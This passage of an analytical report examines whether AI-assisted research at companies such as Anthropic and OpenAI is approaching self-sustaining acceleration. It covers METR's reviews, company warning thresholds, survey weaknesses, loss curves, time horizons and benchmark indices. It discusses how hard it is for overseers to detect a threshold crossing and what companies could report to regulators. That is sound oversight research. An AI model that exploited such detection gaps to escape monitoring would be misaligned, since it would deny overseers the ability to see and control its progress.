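Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same figures. If labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The effort needed also rises as the easier ideas run out, so Cotra puts the necessary speedup after several months of faster progress at around ten times, equivalent to giving every researcher ten days of work time per calendar day. Anthropic's staff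 informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the speedup has to be 8 to 27 times (the cube of two to three), even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The upper end is hard to believe, so either labour accounts for more than a third or AI has sped up progress by less than METR thinks.

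It is also unclear whether AI's contribution can keep growing at the recent rate. Some of the growth may have come from giving more chips to automated researchers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how fast a company can do this, but coding models' share of its computing must have started at 1% or less, and it can't rise above 100%. If Anthropic made a similar change, part of its speedup was a one-off. Once a company has no more chips to reassign, further growth has to come from better models, better algorithms or new chips.

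Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, rather than self-sustaining acceleration, at a doubled pace of progress plausibly caused by AI. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July. A company can cross such a threshold with a feedback loop half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

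### How much faster do researchers work?

Most of what the companies publish concerns code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in the years before coding agents. Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Tom's Hardware lists several more of the company's figures:

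- Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems.
- In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier.
- In a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast.

Nobody has audited these figures, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. They also measure different things. AI can write 80% of the code while saving much less than 80% of the work, if people still decide what to build and check the result. A 52-fold gain on a test program does not mean real training runs could become 52 times as fast, since engineers have presumably optimised those already. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of chips that already run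 at half their maximum efficiency, so better code can at most double it.

Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is some evidence against the view that AI lacks research taste, at least for single decisions inside a project that people have already chosen.

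Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled the overall research output of Anthropic's researchers. In a simple case, if code accounts for a third of research output in a standard economic model, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as before, and other METR staff disagree with the result.

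Surveys outside Anthropic give lower figures. METR (2026) asked technical workers how AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The same people said they worked three times as fast. METR expects speed to rise more than value, for example because people start doing small tasks that were not worth their time before. In answer to the same question about value, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to think the answers are too high.

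Some of these estimates conflict. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, puts the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. Anthropic's staff reported their fourfold gain at almost the same time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, means that the company would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The article calls this very unlikely. The two estimates can't both be right if they refer to the same thing, but staff may have meant something looser, such as how much faster they finish the tasks they give to Claude.

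METR's assessment makes the lowest figures harder to accept for late 2026. Suppose, following Cotra, that labour and experiments matter equally and that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress. A 1.6-fold speedup of labour would then make overall progress only 1.1 times as fast, a fourfold speedup 1.5 times, and a twelvefold speedup 2.2 times. To reach METR's figure of 1.9, labour would have to speed up nearly eightfold. So either AI became much more useful to researchers between the spring and the autumn, or it caused less of the speedup than METR guesses. The first is possible because Anthropic's models improved a great deal.

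Public statements can understate how close a company is to the threshold. In August 2026, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, but had become less confident of this because its tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that statement with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was technically consistent with these numbers, but it gave outsiders a misleading impression of how close the company was.

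### What AI can do without people

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before the speedup that METR measured. Seventeen described roughly the same path. AI would first speed up programming under close human supervision, then handle parts of research projects by itself while people controlled the overall direction, and finally carry out whole research cycles. One professor expected that at this last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

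Leading companies seem to be in the middle of that path. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested such contributions might come soon.

The interviews are better evidence of what well-informed people expected than of how likely an explosion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only 25 took part. Many were found through their publications on self-improving AI or through workshops on related subjects, so the group probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who knew more about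 the latest systems but also had a stake in their success. The interviewers also gave participants a weak definition of automated research, which requires only that a system contribute meaningfully to the development of leading models. Today's systems already meet that definition but are not close to full automation.

Two studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite looked at AI's research abilities more directly. One of them, *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?* (Si and colleagues, 2025), found that AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with human ideas. But a high rating doesn't show that an idea works; someone has to test it.

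Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, found a range of weaknesses in both taste and execution across four attempts at autonomous research, a very small sample. This need not conflict with the earlier finding, because proposing an idea that looks promising is only the first step of a research project.

In a summary of the companies' own tests, Cunningham and colleagues report similarly uneven results, with models generally beating people at optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but often failing at complex debugging. A model can check its score after every attempt at an optimisation problem, but a research project also requires someone to notice wrong results that no score reveals. If models are bad at this, people have to check their work, which takes up some of the time that AI saved. In Burtsev's terms, less of the potential gain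 reaches the next system.

These weaknesses are consistent with METR's estimate of a doubled pace, because METR measured people and AI working together. A researcher with a good idea can hand the programming to an AI agent and test the idea the same day, even if the agent would never have thought of it. The weaknesses are evidence that the systems in these tests could not replace AI researchers, but neither METR nor Anthropic has claimed that they could.

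They also don't show that the loop is far below the threshold. With Chan and colleagues' *r* of 1.39, the loop could become self-sustaining before full automation, perhaps through better programming agents while people still chose every research question. But with Cunningham and colleagues' *r* of 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, and AI seems unlikely to manage that for long without also choosing the questions.

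## Could anyone tell that the threshold had been crossed?

Probably no one could tell at the time. AI progress just above the threshold looks almost the same as progress just below it, and measurements of AI research are too rough to show the difference. Companies therefore watch for something easier to measure, such as a doubling of the pace of progress, which can happen before or after the threshold.

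### What past growth can show

The extreme case, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time, is the hardest to recognise in advance. Ord gives an exact condition for it. Let *f(A)* be the speed at which capability rises once it has reached level *A*. A small gain, *dA*, then takes a time of *dA ÷ f(A)*. Adding up these times from today's level, *A₀*, gives the time needed to pass every finite level:

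*time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to ∞*

Capability reaches infinity by a definite date if this integral converges, meaning that the total is finite, and the speed stays above zero at every level. Otherwise it never does, and if the speed falls to zero at some level, capability gets stuck there.

Suppose capability starts at 2 and at first grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. What happens next depends on *f*:

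- If *f* is proportional to *A*, growth is exponential. Every doubling takes 8.3 months, so infinitely many doublings would take forever.
- If *f* is proportional to *A* log *A*, the growth rate rises by the same amount with each doubling. The *n*th doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/*n*. The doublings keep getting shorter, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so they also take forever.
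- If *f* is proportional to *A*², the growth rate doubles with each doubling. The first takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half, and all of them together take a year.

| Rise in capability | Time if *f* ∝ *A* | Time if *f* ∝ *A* log *A* | Time if *f* ∝ *A*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8.3 months | 5.8 months | 6.0 months |
| 1,000-fold | 6.9 years | 20 months | just under 12 months |
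| 1,000,000-fold | 13.8 years | 25 months | just under 12 months |
| Infinite | never | never | 12 months |

During the first doubling, the speeds in the last two cases differ by at most about 6% at any given level of capability. Someone watching for six months would see that growth was accelerating, but couldn't tell whether capability would become infinite in another six months or never.

A longer record would separate these two curves, but it would not solve the general problem. Capability climbs through any observed range in a finite time, so that range adds a finite amount to the integral. Whether the total is finite depends only on the levels above it. Growth could follow *A*² up to the highest level on record and then slow to *A*, in which case it would never reach infinity, or it could do the reverse. We can settle the matter from data only if we assume that one formula holds at every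 level. Economists' models usually assume that *f* is a power of *A*, which rules out the *A* log *A* case.

Ord's example shows how much the assumption matters. In it, monthly growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on never lead to infinity. This corresponds to an *f* proportional to *A*√(log *A*), which lies between the first two cases in the table. But rates of 10%, 15% and 30% would fit a curve that reaches infinity one month after the last measurement, so an error of five points in the second month's rate is enough to confuse the two.

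Near the threshold, even excellent data would not be enough to tell whether it had been crossed. In this example, capability never reaches infinity if *f* is proportional to *A* log *A*, but it does so after about 69 years if *f* is proportional to *A*(log *A*)^1.01. Even after capability has risen a millionfold, the speeds in the two cases differ by only about 3%.

This distinction is unimportant for most purposes. The *A* log *A* case never reaches infinity, but a thousandfold rise in 20 months would be an intelligence explosion by any everyday standard. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is also easier to test in principle, because it depends only on whether the growth rate rises as AI improves from near today's level, with staff and chips fixed.

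Noise makes it hard to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose *f* is proportional to *A*^1.05 in one world, which is above the threshold, and to *A*^0.95 in another, which is below it. After a tenfold rise in *A*, the growth rate is 12% higher than at the start in the first world and 11% lower in the second. METR's 95% interval for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up was 1.5 to 2.8, which is far too wide to detect a change of that size.

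Ord still considers such measurements useful. If a 1% rise in capability raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%, that is some evidence for an explosion, and if it raises the speed by less, that is some evidence against one. He also suggests looking at how this relationship changes. In the *A*² case, a 1% rise in capability always adds 2% to the speed. In the *A* log *A* case, it adds 2.4% at the start but only 1.1% after capability has risen a thousandfold, so the weakening feedback would be visible in a long enough record.

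### A threshold with no visible jump

The start of self-sustaining acceleration could pass unnoticed. Burtsev shows this with his reproduction number, which is above 1 when an improvement in AI adds more to later research than it takes away by using up easier ideas. As the number rises past 1, a small lead goes from shrinking slowly to growing slowly, with no sudden jump.

Suppose an improvement takes six months to speed up research, and ideas get harder so quickly that, without any feedback, a lead would shrink by 63% in a year. A company with a 1% lead would then have a lead of about 0.97% a year later if the reproduction number is 0.95, and about 1.03% if it is 1.05. Only the second case is over the threshold, but no test of AI could detect the difference. At 1.05, the lead would take about 21 years to double, compared with a little over two years at 1.5. The acceleration also becomes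 easier to see if research speeds up or development cycles get shorter.

Observers could just as easily conclude that the threshold had been crossed when it had not, because extra chips and staff can produce rapid progress below it. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's speedup. Another said AI had led people to try far more experiments, some of which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI.

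Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark graph can't show whether the threshold has been crossed. Researchers would need to estimate, over several development cycles, how much each improvement adds to later research and how much harder research has become. Suppose a new model makes research 15% more productive, but the next improvement of the same size takes 10% more work. The reproduction number is then about 1.5. If each percentage could be off by five points, the reproduction number could be anywhere from 0.67 to 4. Averaging over many cycles would reduce the error, but each cycle takes months, and the true value may change in the meantime.

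The clearest test would be to keep the number of staff and chips at a company fixed and see whether progress kept speeding up, but a company racing against others is unlikely to agree to that.

### Companies' warning levels

Since they can't observe the threshold directly, companies have chosen warning levels that stand in for it. Anthropic's is the doubled pace in its safety policy. Cotra gives the two exact conditions, from the version that took effect in July 2026:

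- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this level. Cotra's view that the company has already met it depends partly on which baseline is used. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped much was 20% above METR's average, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Brinsa notes that a slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later speedup look larger than it was.

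The second condition is easier to meet, because "plausibly" sets a low standard of proof. A low standard makes sense for a warning, since a company that waited for proof might act too late.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of AI self-improvement capability. The "High" level is help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough to meet it. The early sign is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The late sign is an improvement the size of a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

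These choices would give very different amounts of warning. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating example, where *r* is 1.39 and the equation breaks down at 19 months, progress reaches twice its original pace after about nine and a half months and five times after about 15. If a company then took three months to confirm the fivefold pace, progress would already be about 20 times its original pace by month 18. Anthropic's level would give a much earlier warning, especially as the company can act on what it expects without waiting to observe it.

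Earlier warnings are also more likely to be false. In the simple loop described earlier, in which each improvement leads to a smaller one, a strength of 0.5 makes algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without AI, and a strength of 0.8 makes them improve five times as fast, but neither loop sustains itself. A company with a reproduction number of 1.05 could be past the threshold for years without reaching either speed.

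### How good was the evidence?

A warning level is only useful if a company can tell when its models have reached it. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. The company's tests could no longer show this because the model did too well on most of them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises that survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

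Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no".

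METR also thought that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure. The survey was introduced to employees as a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and one label referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Because of its earlier research on software developers, METR had further reason to doubt that people can judge how much AI helps them.

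METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. Anthropic had reached a reasonable conclusion from inadequate evidence. This is worrying in a warning system because the same survey might have looked just as reassuring for a more capable model.

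METR's more fundamental objection was that full automation is the wrong thing to rule out. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. A level based on the pace of progress avoids this problem, because an acceleration can trigger it however much of the work people still do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. According to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still considered the risk low but was less confident, because the model had become too capable for the company's best tests of individual tasks.

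In November, METR published its review of the August report, this time with access to a private version and much other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, because a company should reach a warning level before it is in serious danger.

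METR's judgment was only "plausible", despite its unusual access, because it would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3. The threshold of two is well inside that range, so even an evaluator with most of the relevant data could not say with confidence which side of it Anthropic was on. Anthropic's own private estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low.

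Outsiders also learned of this late, as METR published its review nearly four months after 15 July. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would have made almost eight months of progress at the old rate in that time. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal" because Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence.

### What companies could report

Much of the data that would help exists only inside AI companies, which use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues write that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal use for AI research or don't specify what companies must measure. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and uneven. Chan and colleagues propose that companies send standard reports to governments and independent auditors, some to help estimate how likely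 an explosion is and others to detect its onset.

One sign of onset would be a rising share of research done by AI. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI systems completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. These figures show how quickly AI is taking over the work, but not how much faster research is going. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The figures also don't show whether AI has taken over the work that limits progress.

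The pace of algorithmic progress is another sign, and METR had recommended in May that Anthropic report it. Algorithmic efficiency is the quantity that grows in most models of an intelligence explosion, so regular measurements would show whether its growth rate was rising, though not why. They could also mislead. Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains in measured efficiency come from training larger models with a design that benefits from scale.

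Measures of individual productivity are becoming harder to interpret. METR (2026) points out that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long each task takes. Code counts are hard to interpret for a different reason. One example, from a comment on Kwa's estimate, is researchers who used to spend half their time coding and whose other work is a strict bottleneck. Even if coding took no time at all, they would produce at most twice as much code as before. So the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported suggests that its engineers now use more code for each result or that much of the code is worth less, but the count alone can't show which.

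Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for automated researchers, so that they can estimate the likelihood of an explosion. METR similarly suggested tracking spending on each input. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing went into research, which made their second estimate unreliable. Real figures would give a better idea of how well extra researchers can replace experiments.

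Spending data would also reveal some one-off boosts, such as moving chips from other uses to automated researchers. But past spending choices can't show what would happen if research labour became a thousand times cheaper. Chan and colleagues therefore also want evidence on whether experiments, data, long training runs or tasks that only people can do are holding progress back.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, is one of the best-known measures of AI progress, but Ord considers it a poor way to detect an explosion. Like the average time between failures, it would become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. That system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and other systems could solve much harder problems with much less computing power.

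Ord would rather have companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. Capability can become infinite in finite time only if rounds of improvement shorten towards zero fast enough, so these figures would show how close a company was to a practical minimum. Regulators could also see how much time they had between generations. It would also help to know the day most employees could first use a model, a date METR has already used for Anthropic. This can be well before the model's public release, and the company may never release it.

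Generation times alone can't show where the threshold is. In the earlier example with three-month rounds, progress accelerated although no round got shorter. Progress could also slow down as rounds got shorter, for example if a company cut its rounds from three months to one but the gain from each fell by more than two thirds. To see whether the feedback was strengthening, an auditor would need to know the length of each round, the gain from it, and the staff and computing power it used.

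## How far can trends in current systems be extrapolated?

Trends have predicted the direction of AI progress well but its speed poorly. The best-known extrapolation from early 2025, of METR's time horizons, greatly underestimated how fast they would grow. Trends are even less useful for predicting the height of an intelligence explosion, because each tracks a single measure, and most of these measures stop being informative once systems are somewhat more capable than today's.

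### Scaling laws and loss

The most regular trend is in how well language models predict text, which is measured by their loss, also called log-perplexity. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51.

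In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Later researchers usually write the law as:

*loss = E + k ÷ C^a*

*C* is training compute, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate *E* and the constants *k* and *a* from small training runs. Kaplan and colleagues left out *E* and found that *a* was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11%.

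A scaling curve can hold far beyond the models it was fitted to. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But each curve describes one way of building models. Better data or a new design changes the curve's constants, and the curve can't be used to predict when researchers will find such improvements. In a software-driven explosion, the methods would keep changing while the compute hardly grew.

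### From loss to abilities

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, but it could not do this for every ability. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 did far better than any of the earlier models.

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right:

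| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's chance of getting each token right can rise steadily while its score for whole answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement.

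Even with smooth scoring, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Researchers can now often predict average scores on familiar benchmarks from smaller models built in the same way, but they still struggle to predict when a particular new ability will appear. In a multiple-choice test, for example, the score depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer, which its overall loss does not show. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would go with which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

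AI's usefulness for research could change suddenly even if the underlying progress is smooth. A research project resembles the ten-token answer but has many more steps. If a project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets 97% of the steps right succeeds 5% of the time, and one that gets 99.5% right succeeds 61% of the time. In practice, researchers notice and fix many of their mistakes, which makes the change less steep.

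### The break in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks loss is the trend to watch. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's code.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If a model gave the right token a typical probability of 50%, its successor a year later would give it 51% at the old pace and 58% at the new one.

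Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. If compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls a little less each year. Under such a law, a company that had been doubling its effective compute every year would have to multiply it by roughly 128 every year to make loss fall seven times as fast.

A company that had fallen behind might manage that for a short time. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem with a model codenamed Spud in about March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. The flat stretch before the break fits this explanation, since *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. If gw is right, the steep fall will end once OpenAI has caught up.

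Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial check. Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years before. So catching up may explain much, but not all, of OpenAI's break.

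The size of the break is uncertain too. Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the shape is an artefact, but is concerned that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are 10% longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises by 10% even though the model predicts the text equally well. Without a correction, this would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the later acceleration.

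Loss also leaves out everything models learn after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, a difference due mainly to o3's much greater amount of reinforcement learning. Someone who tracked only loss between 2023 and 2025 would have missed the rise of reasoning models.

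In 2026, OpenAI's language-model loss fell suddenly, but METR found no matching break in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning. Benchmark scores reflect that skill, while loss measures only how well a model predicts one token at a time.

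### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than loss because it is measured in human working time. METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to AI systems, then estimates the length of task that a system completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the longest horizon of any system was about an hour, and it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

Later estimates showed much faster growth. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports that after METR updated its tasks in early 2026, models from 2024 and 2025 showed a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old seven-month trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The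 old trend, carried forward from March 2025, would have given a horizon of about seven hours.

The difference matters even more over longer forecasts. On the old trend, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in mid-2029. If the task length starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, AI would get there around September 2027.

But these figures don't form a single curve, because METR has changed its tasks. The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) mentions a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. An increase from that to 27 hours in a year implies a doubling time of nearly five months, not 3.6.

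METR had to change its tasks because they were becoming too easy for AI systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and by February 2026 even an expanded set was nearly saturated. Longer tasks are expensive to time. Timing a 200-hour task means paying someone for five weeks, and one person's time is a poor estimate. Some people also fail, and METR has to guess the length of tasks that nobody completes.

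These problems affect the horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with various corrections to the human times, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

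Equal proportional increases in how long tasks take people may also be unequal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth in AI time horizons through that range thus took little improvement in capability. This can't explain the later growth, because difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range.

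Success on such tasks can also overstate what AI can do at work. METR reports in one of its *Notes* that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people in the study. Once that happens, the time a person needs is no longer a natural measure of how hard a task is for AI.

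### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a trend over many years. Epoch AI says that models usually saturate a benchmark within one to three years, so its index combines many benchmarks, using models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one to link the two. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, from 137 for o1-mini that month to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only about 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

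Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. A trend line starting at o1-mini and rising 14 points a year would have reached about 167 by then, so the new record was roughly six months ahead of the trend. That is a large gap, but the 90% intervals for recent models extend about three points either way, and a few months of data aren't enough to establish whether the slope has changed permanently.

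The history of the index supports two extrapolations. One is that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, sped up again when AI began to help with research, and will keep speeding up. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests the other in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) by looking at each company separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each was fairly steady before and after. Perhaps both companies got the same one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. In that case the faster pace would continue, but there would be no reason to expect another doubling.

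This is a serious alternative to METR's guess that AI caused most of the speedup at Anthropic. AI may still have contributed, since the change in slope could have several causes. The data can't settle the question because several differently shaped curves fit the scores about equally well, as Epoch AI found when it studied the 2024 speedup.

### The choice of measure

Whether progress looks linear, exponential or finished can depend entirely on the scale. Ord illustrates this with chess and its logarithmic Elo ratings. Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent whose strength never changes and gains 100 rating points a year. Ignoring draws, its results would be:

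| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same program's rating rises in a straight line while its odds of winning grow exponentially and its share of games won levels off. Similarly, a steady gain of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, since each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points.

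A change of scale can even make faster-than-exponential growth slower than exponential. Suppose capability is 10 in the first year, 10⁴ in the second, 10⁹ in the third and 10¹⁶ in the fourth. It multiplies by a thousand, then by a hundred thousand, then by ten million, which is faster than exponential. Its logarithms are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which multiply by 4, then 2.25, then about 1.8, so they grow slower than exponentially. Ord points out that growth to infinity is more robust to a change of scale, because if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

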